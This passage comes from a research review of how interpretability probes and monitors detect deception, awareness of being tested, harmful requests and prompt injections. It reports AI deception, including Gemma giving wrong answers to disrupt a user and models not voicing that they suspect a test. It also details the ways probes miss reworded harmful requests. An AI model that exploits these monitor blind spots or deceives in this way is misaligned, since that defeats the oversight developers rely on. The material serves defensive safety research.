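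Some of the best evidence of merging comes from work on languages. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Anthropic found features in Claude that English, French and Chinese share. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models handle equivalent questions in different languages with the same circuits, even when no language dominates the training data. But in the final layers, changing a small set of features was enough to change the language of the answer. If this holds generally, a probe near the middle of the network should depend less on the mode of presentation than one near the end.

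Descriptions are a harder test than translations. To say where the director of a certain film was born, a model first has to work out who the director is. *Before the Word* (2026) reviews several such experiments. One found that models identify the unnamed person or thing in early layers but look up the requested fact about it in late ones. Copying a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers, which suggests that the model often had the information it needed, but too late to use it.

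Other results suggest that merging is incomplete. *Double Trouble* (2026) trained 40 models, including bilingual ones that learned English and one of eight other languages, and compared where 1,000 concepts fell on 50 contrasts in meaning. The choice of second language changed where English concepts fell, sometimes towards opposite ends of a contrast, even after the researchers had explicitly aligned the models' representations. This shows that the shared space keeps traces of the languages that formed it, but because the differences are between models, they don't show that any one model has two states for a concept.

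*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) found that individual models hardly ever recalled a fact consistently across languages when they failed to represent the people or things in the question alike in those languages. Prompts that made these representations more alike also made the answers more consistent.

There may be a general reason why merging fails. A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a failure known as the reversal curse. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have no built-in tendency to connect their representations of the same thing when it appears in different contexts. A person who reads about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics, and separately about the centre of political change in the French Revolution,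 easily connects both with Paris, but a transformer might not.

### What models answer under different names

The most direct evidence on expressions that refer to the same thing comes from Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. They collected 14,672 facts and found other names for the people and things in them using Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader from "NYT" to "The New York Times". They then asked thirteen models the same question using the Wikipedia article's title and using another name. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms.

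In a preliminary test on a different set of questions, Pythia-12B was right under one name and wrong under the other in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. That percentage understates the model's inconsistency, because the remaining pairs include 6,775 in which it was wrong under both names. When it answered correctly under the article's title (7,106 pairs), it was wrong under the other name 40% of the time (2,821 pairs).

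Across the thirteen models, spelling variants such as a missing accent disturbed the answers least, and aliases and abbreviations disturbed them most. This is roughly what we would expect if modes matter, because a missing accent doesn't change the way the name picks out the person, whereas a pseudonym may. But the wording may also explain the difference, since a pseudonym replaces more of the text, and longer alternative names, which often keep some of the original words, did better than initials. Some of the alternative names are also bare surnames or first names. Nishida and colleagues removed names that matched another entry in their database, but a model asked about a surname might still have answered about someone else.

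They also found signs that models partly link the names. In all ten models with public training data, accuracy under an alternative name rose with the total number of mentions of the person or thing, even after the researchers controlled for the frequency of that particular name. This wouldn't happen if a model stored a separate set of facts under each name. The correlation was small, at 0.146 for Pythia-12B. The frequency of the name itself had a separate and weaker correlation of 0.064, so the names aren't fully merged either.

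When asked directly whether two names referred to the same thing, Pythia-12B answered yes for only 33% of the true pairs and no for 71% of the false ones, an average of 52%, which is barely better than guessing. The model was not trained to follow instructions, so some of its errors may come from a general difficulty with yes-or-no questions. In several model families, larger models were more consistent from one name to another, with some exceptions, but none of the thirteen models tested was fully consistent. All of them are far weaker than current frontier models, which may be more consistent.

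An earlier test took its design from Frege. In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) had GPT-3.5 rephrase or translate a question and then answer both versions. Its answers about Olympic downhill medallists agreed across English paraphrases 61.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% when it answered the identical question twice. But a paraphrase still picks out the athlete by event, year and medal, so it probably changes the wording without changing the mode of presentation. When two names for the same thing produce different answers, wording alone could therefore explain some of the difference.

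A wrong answer about Jack Back isn't yet a safety problem either, because a model that has no information linked to that name can't do much with it. This gives defenders of the referent view a better reply than merging alone. To misuse its information about an organism, a model has to connect the description to that information, and doing so will probably activate the state that the monitor reads.

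Pierre's case shows how this reply can fail. He never connects London with Londres, yet he gets around London well because he learned what he needs under its English name. A language model could be in his position if it had learned enough about a thing under each of two presentations without connecting them. That seems unlikely for famous things, which many texts describe in many ways, at least if the model was not under pressure from a monitor during training. The small effects of frequency in the work on names weakly support this guess.

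### The cost of cutting too finely

Someone convinced by Pierre might conclude that a monitor should track fine-grained content, counting each mode of presentation separately. They would then have to decide how finely to divide the modes, and Bjerring and Schwarz argue in *Granularity problems* that no way of dividing up content fits everything we expect of it. If content is coarse, a discovery counts as a triviality, as Frege saw. Dividing it very finely separates "I nearly fell" from "I almost fell", and "it is raining" from "il pleut". If no two sentences shared a content, saying that Euclid believed there are infinitely many primes would attribute an essentially English belief to someone who spoke no English.

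Frege's test, whether someone could accept one sentence and reject the other, is meant to distinguish meanings more finely than reference does but less finely than wording does. Bjerring and Schwarz point out that the result depends on the person. An algebra student may wonder whether "x = ln y" and "y = eˣ" could differ in truth, while the teacher finds it obvious that they can't. Similarly, two descriptions of plague might count as one mode in a large model and as two in a small one, so a monitor's list of modes drawn up for one model may not suit its successor.

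They also raise a difficulty that arises even for a single thinker. In a long series of equations, each a trivial rearrangement of the one before, anyone competent sees that neighbours are equivalent, so by Frege's test neighbours have the same content. But the first and last equations are not obviously equivalent, so by the same test they have different contents. These results contradict each other, because if each equation has the same content as the next, the first has the same content as the last.

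The geometry of probes produces the same pattern. Five descriptions of an organism might each shift the activations by 4 standard deviations, in a direction 20 degrees further round than the one before. With the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations, a probe fitted to the first description would catch 92% of texts that use the second, 77% for the third, 37% for the fourth and 5% for the fifth. Yet a probe fitted to any description would catch 92% of texts that use a neighbouring one. Any line between one mode of presentation and the next would therefore separate two descriptions that a single probe catches almost equally well.

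Bjerring and Schwarz say one way to avoid the problem is to study relations between expressions, such as whether a thinker treats them as equivalent, instead of assigning contents. A thinker can treat one expression as equivalent to a second, and the second as equivalent to a third, without treating the first as equivalent to the third. Developers can similarly test whether a probe fitted to one description detects another at the chosen threshold, without settling how many modes of presentation there are. The objection therefore counts against using fine-grained content to specify monitors, but it doesn't affect the four conditions for a miss, since none of them is stated in terms of content.

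The remaining problem is the amount of data that testing requires. A developer needs roughly a hundred harmful examples of each description to measure a recall of about 90% to within six percentage points, and so has to decide which descriptions are worth testing.

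## The case that the answer depends on what is being monitored

Which descriptions are worth testing may depend on the concept. On a third view, how finely a monitor has to distinguish depends on how its target is defined, so tracking the referent is enough for plague but not for lies. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and so on how the speaker thinks of what the statement is about.

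A statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false under the mode of presentation that the statement uses. The model that called David Guetta a DJ and Jack Back an actor had probably just failed to connect the two names, which belong to the same man, in which case its answer was an honest mistake. If beliefs had only coarse referential content, the model would believe that this man is a DJ and say that he is an actor, as a liar would.

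Awareness of being tested is similar. A model may know that researchers test models with HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and still answer one of those requests without realising that it comes from HarmBench or that the model itself is being tested.

### Who can label the examples

If facts about the world determine what a monitor should detect, experts can label examples without looking at any model. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological content into three sets, from a few extremely dangerous topics to ordinary biology. Because it sorts by subject matter, the same prompts and labels work for every model. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models.

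Labels for deception have to take the model into account. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, another developer's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, so "I am Qwen" was false but not deceptive. By contrast, when they gave Gemini roles from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and then told it to stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini. Two false statements about the speaker's identity may therefore need different labels, and a label that is right for one model may be wrong for another that interprets the prompt differently.

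To study test awareness, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested. The sign appeared in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a collection of exam questions, but in only 5% of its answers to HarmBench. Both are benchmarks, so a label based on the prompts' source would count every prompt as a test. If the sign is accurate, that label is wrong about what the model believed for 95% of the HarmBench prompts. Telling the model that it was under evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, so the sign doesn't just follow the format of exam questions.

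Before this training, the model's written reasoning referred to tests in two ways. On MMLU, it remarked in 34.5% of cases that it was looking at a test question, but never that someone might be evaluating it. On HarmBench, it made the first remark in 0.5% of cases and the second in 14%. These are close to being two modes of presentation of one fact. A monitor built from exam questions might miss the model's suspicion that someone is checking its safety, which is the suspicion that matters if the concern is that models behave better while being tested.

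A defender of the referent view can accept nearly all of this. A model's beliefs are part of the world too, so a probe that detects lies tracks one more kind of thing and, like a smoke alarm, doesn't have to understand what it tracks. That seems right about the probe, but someone has to label the examples used to train and test it, and for lies and test awareness, the labels depend on what a particular model believed.

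### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Besides modes of presentation, a monitor might have to capture propositions and attitudes. Chalmers separates concepts, such as "kill" and "humans", from propositions, which combine concepts into something true or false, and from attitudes, such as believing a proposition or wanting it to be true. The concepts "kill" and "humans" are active both when a model represents "kill humans" and when it represents "don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition doesn't reveal the model's attitude toward it. "The humans are dead" might be a model's goal, its belief about a battle in a history book, or something it supposes to work out what would follow.

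Chalmers wants researchers to build a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain move wins, then the goal of making that move. Most monitors detect something closer to a single concept, and this matters more for some of the three safety concepts than for others.

A concept-level monitor for plague can detect that a text is about plague, but it can't distinguish a plan to release the bacterium from a rule against releasing it. This hardly matters for the most dangerous content, because a list of steps that a laboratory must never carry out still gives the reader those steps.

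To detect deception, a monitor needs to track more than what a concept refers to. "I will mislead the auditor" and "I must not mislead the auditor" share their main concepts, so a monitor that flags both will raise an alarm about a model resolving to be honest. A better monitor might detect the proposition that the auditor will think the losses are small, but that still wouldn't be enough to identify deception. A model planning a fraud has this as a goal, while a model helping to investigate someone else's fraud may believe the same proposition without wanting it to be true.

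A monitor for the concept of a test should respond when a teacher asks for help writing an exam. But the proposition that matters for safety is that this conversation is a test. A model might believe this, give it a 10% chance, or merely suppose it because a user has asked how the model would behave if it were being tested.

Researchers can detect some propositions as well as concepts. Chalmers describes a method in which one probe finds names in a text, another finds countries, and a third detects which name the model has linked to which country. Together, the probes yield propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Attitudes are harder to detect. Probes suit belief-like states because researchers can check what a model represents against the facts, but Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

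### Fitting the monitor to a threat

Natarajan and colleagues recommend a practical version of this view. Developers should first decide which kind of deception they fear, such as a model concealing dangerous abilities or misleading users about how uncertain it is. They should then write training instructions that contrast honesty with that kind of deception, test the probe on scenarios that match the threat, and consider combining several such probes. In the paper's synthetic tests, probes matched to a kind of deception usually beat a general one. However, matched probes have lower recall on deception outside the chosen threat.

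The threat also determines whether a coarse signal is enough. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes detected whether a model was operating under instructions to deceive, rather than whether the deception succeeded. Such probes could suit a developer who worries about customers instructing a model to mislead the public, since they flag the model even if its answer happens to be correct, but they are wrong for a developer who wants to stop false statements from reaching readers. If a model deceives on its own initiative, there is no such instruction to detect.

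Biology is harder to classify when a monitor is supposed to detect a user's purpose. The labelling rule in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) counts a conversation as harmful if it gives usable guidance for a weapon, even in a hypothetical or academic framing. The rule also covers conversations that link biological agents to deliberate harm, and it exempts medical, historical and defensive discussion that gives no guidance for an attack, so it depends partly on content and partly on what people want.

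For many requests, the correct response depends on the user's purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same question can be harmless from one person and harmful from another. BioTIER's middle set contains 149 prompts of this sort, about research that models should discuss with verified researchers but not with the general public. As with deception, an attitude matters here, but it is the user's attitude, and the model's activations contain at most an estimate of it. If a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner type the same words into a new conversation, the activations for those words are the same, so no probe can tell the two people apart, however finely it distinguishes modes of presentation.

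*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for checking users, on the grounds that content-based restrictions suit biology poorly. In the scheme in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, a system detects doubtful questions and then uses verified information about the user to decide whether to answer. The division between targets works under this arrangement because the monitor only has to recognise the content, but it fails if the developer expects the monitor to recognise purpose as well.

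### Cheap outward signs

If deception had a reliable side effect, a monitor could look for the side effect and ignore the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues point out that interrogation works partly like this, because liars tend to be under stress even though lying doesn't require it. In 2025 they thought language models had a comparable sign, because models that deceived strategically wrote out their intention first and struggled to carry out anything complicated without doing so. A monitor could therefore read the text.

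They also discuss detecting any statement the model believes to be false, which is a broader target than deception. Developers could question a model after each task and run the detector on its answers. This might expose even a model that had misled someone by saying only true things, if it had to lie under questioning. But the detector would still need labels for what the model believes, and it is unclear how to label fiction and role-play, where models say false things without trying to fool anyone.

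A sign of test awareness that works for one model can fail for the next. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11% to 2.3%. Anyone relying on a monitor that searched for such remarks would have concluded that awareness had dropped by about four-fifths. The question itself may have prompted some of the recognition, so the figures don't establish how often either model noticed during the conversation, but they do suggest that it is risky to treat silence as a lack of awareness.

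A coarse monitor can therefore be enough to detect deception as long as the sign it tracks still accompanies deception. To know whether it does, someone has to keep comparing the sign with a better measure of what the model believes and intends.

### If there is no fact about what a model believes

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* raises a problem for Chalmers's thought log that goes back to the philosophers W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson. Suppose we attribute beliefs and desires to a system by looking for the interpretation that makes best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. Several incompatible interpretations may do this equally well, and the contents of the log would then depend on which one the interpreter chose.

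Smith and colleagues explain why the problem is worse for language models than for animals. If we know that a dog wants food, we can infer from its movements where it thinks the food is. But we are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires. They gave Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, a multiple-choice biology question, told it to reply with one letter, and warned it that the right answer would help the user build a weapon. The model frequently gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It may have wanted to deceive the user and given itself away, or it may have read the prompt as an instruction to answer wrongly instead of refusing.

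In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) identify another ambiguity, between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer can accept a client's innocence during a trial without believing in it. Both states affect what the lawyer says, and Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes could tell them apart in a model. They suggest varying the evidence and the practical stakes, because belief should respond to evidence, while acceptance also changes with the stakes.

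Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some reassurance. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, working out who is the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they requested 16 outputs, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number z between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

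logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and α and β are fixed for each prompt. With α = 0 and β = 2, for example, a degree of belief of 0.8 gives a 94% chance of a yes.

For the most capable models, a z inferred from some answers ranked pairs of cases correctly on the others about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, which fits Chalmers's suggestion that a system whose verdict changes with the prompt may have no stable belief. So capable models seem to have something like a degree of belief, at least on yes-or-no questions where they have no reason to mislead anyone. The experiment doesn't reveal their goals, which a monitor for strategic deception would also have to track.

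Some indeterminacy is harmless. Smith and colleagues imagine someone who has left a keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes the keycard is on the bed, in the bedroom or in a coat pocket, but a colleague doesn't need to settle that to know whether the person can open the office door. If two interpretations of a model imply the same behavior in every case, a monitor can ignore the difference between them. If they imply different behavior, a test may distinguish them, as when Gemini dropped its MASK roles on request but continued to claim to be Qwen.

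Disagreements that nobody can test yet are the problem, because they make recall uncertain. Suppose that 100 transcripts look deceptive, of which 60 are clear cases and 40 might be role-play. A monitor flags 57 of the clear cases and 8 of the doubtful ones. If the doubtful cases are not deception, its recall is 95% and it has raised 8 false alarms. If they are, its recall is 65%. A developer can report both figures, but more transcripts of the same sort won't show which is right.

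Smith and colleagues mention that the target could be defined by behaviour alone. A monitor could look for false statements whatever the model believes, or developers could measure whether a model acts differently when a prompt makes it more obvious that the model is being tested. People could then label the examples without deciding what the model thinks. But a monitor for false statements would treat the wrong answer about Jack Back the same as a lie, and it would miss a model that misleads people using only true statements.

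## Whether probes for dangerous requests learn the hazard or its wording

Dangerous requests are easier to label than lies. Whether a text asks how to build a bomb doesn't depend on what the model believes, and researchers have published large collections of harmful and harmless requests. Probes trained on these collections usually classify new examples from the same collections almost perfectly. But different people wrote the harmful and harmless requests, for different purposes and in different styles, and a probe can use any of these differences to tell them apart.

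### Near-perfect on familiar collections

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested how much this matters in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, drawn from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for a boundary between two sets of vectors, on the last layer's activations at the final token of each request. The harmful requests came from seven public collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The harmless ones came from Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions, and from two sets of factual questions.

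When the training and test requests came from the same collections, accuracy exceeded 98%. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca plus one harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on collections that the probes had never seen. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on them is the same as recall. For three of the seven models, the results were:

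| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy on the training collections' test split | Accuracy on Dolly (harmless) | Recall on HarmBench | Recall on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
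| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The best of the fourteen combinations, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with BeaverTailsEval, still missed more than half of the harmful requests. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and reading the first or middle layer didn't help much either.

Grammar may explain part of the collapse. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe trained to separate ForbiddenQuestions from Alpaca could do very well by classifying questions as harmful and instructions as harmless, but it would then classify nearly everything in AdvBench as harmless. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation in isolation, but their other experiments lend it some support.

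### Harmless requests in a harmful style

One of these experiments replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases and has no access to a language model. On familiar collections, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most pairs of collections. So a classifier can score well on that test using vocabulary alone. The comparison can't show that the probes also relied on vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

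In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless, depending on the model and the collections. When GPT-4o then reworded these requests to break up the original sentence pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

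The probes evidently responded to the sentence pattern, though two details of the experiment weaken the evidence somewhat. First, Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to choose replacements that look or sound like the original words, and one of the examples they gave it turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". A language model might well process that as a misspelling, in which case its activations would still partly concern the crime. Second, they reworded only the harmless versions. A probe that treats any unfamiliar style as harmless would do well on those, and the results on HarmBench suggest that these probes often do that. The recovery therefore shows that the false alarms depended on the pattern, but not that the probes would catch harmful requests reworded in the same way.

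Individual words also affected the probes. The XSTest collection includes 250 harmless requests that use alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these requests.

### Missing from the activations, or missed by the training

These results show that the probes did not isolate harmfulness. Wang and colleagues go further and suggest that the models' internal representations mostly reflect the structure of a request and not its meaning. They base this on a plot of the activations in which harmful requests and their harmless rewrites fall close together. But such a plot shows only the directions in which activations vary most, and a probe may be able to tell the two kinds of request apart along a direction with little overall variation.

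Accuracy at a fixed threshold isn't enough to answer the question either. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught none of the HarmBench requests and flagged 10.2% of the harmless ones from Dolly, but these figures don't show how the requests below the threshold were ranked. The AUROC could be anywhere from 0, if every HarmBench request scored below every Dolly request, to 0.898, if every HarmBench request scored above the 89.8% of Dolly requests that weren't flagged. Even an AUROC of 0.5 would show only that this one direction is uninformative.

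There is good evidence that the models could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a request was harmful, the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of each collection correctly, including HarmBench. This doesn't quite prove that the distinction was in the activations the probes had read, because the question may have led the models to compute something they otherwise would not have.

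Other probes did detect harmful intent when the model wasn't asked about it. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted a direction to only 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, in twelve models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The test requests included three collections not used in the fitting, one of which was HarmBench. The average AUROC was 0.982, and recall was 79.7% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The test also included more requests from AdvBench and Alpaca, which presumably raised the average.

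Llorente-Saguer's method differed from Wang and colleagues' in several ways, and it is hard to say which mattered most. Both of Llorente-Saguer's training collections consist of instructions, so the probe couldn't separate them by telling questions from commands. Llorente-Saguer also removed the final punctuation, which alone separates the two collections almost perfectly, because AdvBench requests all end in a full stop and Alpaca's usually don't. And the probe took the highest value of each activation over the whole request, rather than reading only the final token.

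The direction a probe finds depends partly on whether it reads the whole request or only the end. In the same layer of the same models, these two kinds of reading gave directions about 73 degrees apart, yet each direction still ranked requests well when applied to the other kind. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to how it reads activations, not a unique feature for harm. In the terms used earlier, harmfulness has more than one vehicle even within a single model and language.

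### Pairs that differ only in what matters

The probe could succeed on HarmBench by responding either to harm or to topics that often come up in harmful requests. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) adapted Llorente-Saguer's method to five models and tested it on pairs of requests with the same topic and a similar form. One request in each pair asks for help with a harmful action, and the other asks for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malicious software during an authorised investigation. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

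On a broad test of AdvBench against XSTest, the probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999. On the main set of 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request, the AUROCs fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With the thresholds unchanged, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones (69 of 70 for the Llama model).

The same probes rarely blocked XSTest's harmless requests, on which Wang and colleagues' probes had raised many false alarms. A probe can therefore learn to ignore the word "kill" in a question about software and still fail to distinguish spreading malicious software from studying it. Classifiers that Schwarz trained on the words alone also did worse on the pairs, so part of the difficulty comes from the training data and would affect any classifier.

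Relabelling can help only if the activations contain the distinction. When Schwarz trained new probes on the matched pairs for three of the five models, the probes recovered the distinction. This is the best direct evidence that the broad training had failed to isolate information the activations already contained. It doesn't settle what the new probes learned, because the language models that wrote the pairs may have given the harmful or the harmless member a distinctive style.

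Work on prompt injection provides a similar comparison with tighter controls. A prompt injection is text planted in an email, file or web page that tells an AI agent to do something its user didn't ask for. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found that the usual test for probes that detect these injections is easy enough to do well on without access to the model. They reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the length of the texts.

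To remove these clues, Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with the same moment of the same task without the injection, and with a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They then trained one type of classifier on six models' activations, both with and without such cases in the training data. The median results for applications that the probes had seen in training, at the default threshold of 0.5, were:

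| Training data | False alarms without an injection | False alarms on harmless notices in the attack's format | Attacks caught without the formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual examples | 59% | 95% | 97% |
| Usual examples plus matched cases | 17% | 11% | 96% |

Both rows used the same model, activations and type of classifier, so the improvement came from the training examples. In applications new to the probes, false alarms stayed low, at 6% and 10%. But there the probes with matched training caught only 58% of attacks without the formatting, while those with the usual training caught 89%. The matched probes still ranked these attacks fairly well, so at least part of the loss came from an unsuitable threshold.

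### Leaving out whole collections

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single harmful collection, far less data than a developer would use. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 collections of harmful requests, prompt injections and ordinary text, with about 105,000 examples, and left out each collection in turn. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, AUROC was 0.996 when every collection contributed to both training and testing, and 0.912 when the test collection was left out of training. Recall on HarmBench was 42.8% at a threshold of 0.5, which is well above zero but still poor for a monitor.

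Fomin also checked which sparse autoencoder features the classifiers relied on. For the Llama model, 14 of the top 50 features (28%) lost at least half their weight in the classifier when a single collection was left out of the training data. For a Gemma model, the share was 44%. Such features probably identify a collection rather than an attack. But removing the 14 Llama features changed AUROC by only a tenth of a percentage point, because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

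David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried a cheap remedy. They appended a short instruction to each request that told the model to classify it, and read the activations at the end of that instruction. They then withdrew the addition before the model answered, so it had no effect on the user. Again, the probe never saw the test collection in training. On HarmBench, the results were:

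| Model | No addition: AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Classify as "A" or "B": AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms | Classify as "malicious" or "benign": AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 24% | 0.900 | 5% | 0.911 | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.891 | 31% | 0.943 | 41% | 0.927 | 47% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.851 | 17% | 0.933 | 47% | 0.921 | 62% |

The meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved AUROC about as much as the real labels did, so the improvement hardly depended on telling the model what to look for. Recall at a strict threshold was higher with the real labels on all three models. With the meaningless labels, Llama's AUROC rose by nine points but its recall fell from 24% to 5%, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have chosen a much worse monitor.

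David and Fomin also measured Gemma's direction from harmless to malicious requests separately for each source of malicious requests. Without added text, these directions had an average cosine of 0.18, so they were nearly at right angles. Adding the instruction to classify raised the average to 0.90. A direction computed from all sources but one then separated the remaining source from harmless text with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. However, adding irrelevant text to the end of the request had much the same effect on this AUROC, so where the probe reads the activations may matter more than the act of classifying. In the Llama and Qwen models, the directions were well aligned even without added text. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself, and they point out that their added instruction is the kind of pattern that misled Wang and colleagues' probes.

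Better probes may also add little to what the model already does. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared probes with the model's own refusals and found no advantage for the probes when their thresholds were set so that they flagged harmless requests as often as the model refused them.

### Probes for biological weapons

General collections of harmful requests range from fraud to explosives. A monitor for biological weapons has a narrower target, so covering many ways of describing it should be easier. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary note by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues that Anthropic published in 2024, was an early attempt. It compared probes on raw activations with probes on sparse autoencoder features, using mostly machine-written prompts about harmful and harmless biology.

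The feature-based probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw probe 0.90 on a test set of prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or re-encoded as strings of letters and digits. The gap was smaller on the original prompts. In one example, the raw probe classified a harmless question about recovering from pneumonia differently depending on whether it was written in full or in text-message shorthand, while the feature-based probe correctly labelled both versions harmless. But on prompts written by people, the raw probe did as well or slightly better.

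Features also made it easier to see what the probes had learned. Bricken and colleagues found that one feature counting strongly towards "harmless" responded to a matter of style unrelated to danger. Removing the feature made the scores worse because, in several of the machine-written sets, that style occurred mostly in harmless prompts. The raw probe had learned the same irrelevant cue, and both probes could mistake harmful prompts for harmless ones when it was present. Representing the text with more abstract features helped with unfamiliar languages but did not stop the probe from learning a misleading pattern in the examples.

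By 2026, Anthropic had much stronger results with raw activations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe used activations from all layers at once and performed worse with fewer. Training averaged its score over 16 consecutive tokens, so a single alarming word had little effect.

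The probe's threshold was set so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe was then tested on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get harmful information. None of these people had contributed to the training data. In about 1.4% of the exchanges, the model gave a harmful answer that the probe didn't flag. The probe did better than a small language model trained for the same task and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also made different mistakes from these classifiers, so averaging its score with the Haiku-based classifier's worked better than using either alone.

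This is far from the collapse that Wang and colleagues reported, even though the people in the test had good reason to vary their descriptions. Unlike a probe on requests, this probe also keeps running while the model writes its answer. That helps because a user may refer to a substance indirectly, but a detailed answer usually has to state the dangerous information at some point. However, the results aren't broken down by how the user or the model described the hazard, so the rates for rare descriptions could be much higher than the 1.4% average.

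The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did, even though all had the same threshold on WildChat. We would expect this if the probe responds partly to scientific topics, as Schwarz's probes did to security topics. Ordinary conversations contain little advanced biology, so a threshold set on them can be much too low for biologists' requests.

Anthropic uses the probe as a first filter. In a December 2025 trial on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Only about one in 110 of the cases the probe passed on were flagged, so the probe can react to a broad topic as long as a more discerning classifier makes the decision.

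### Models that read DNA and proteins

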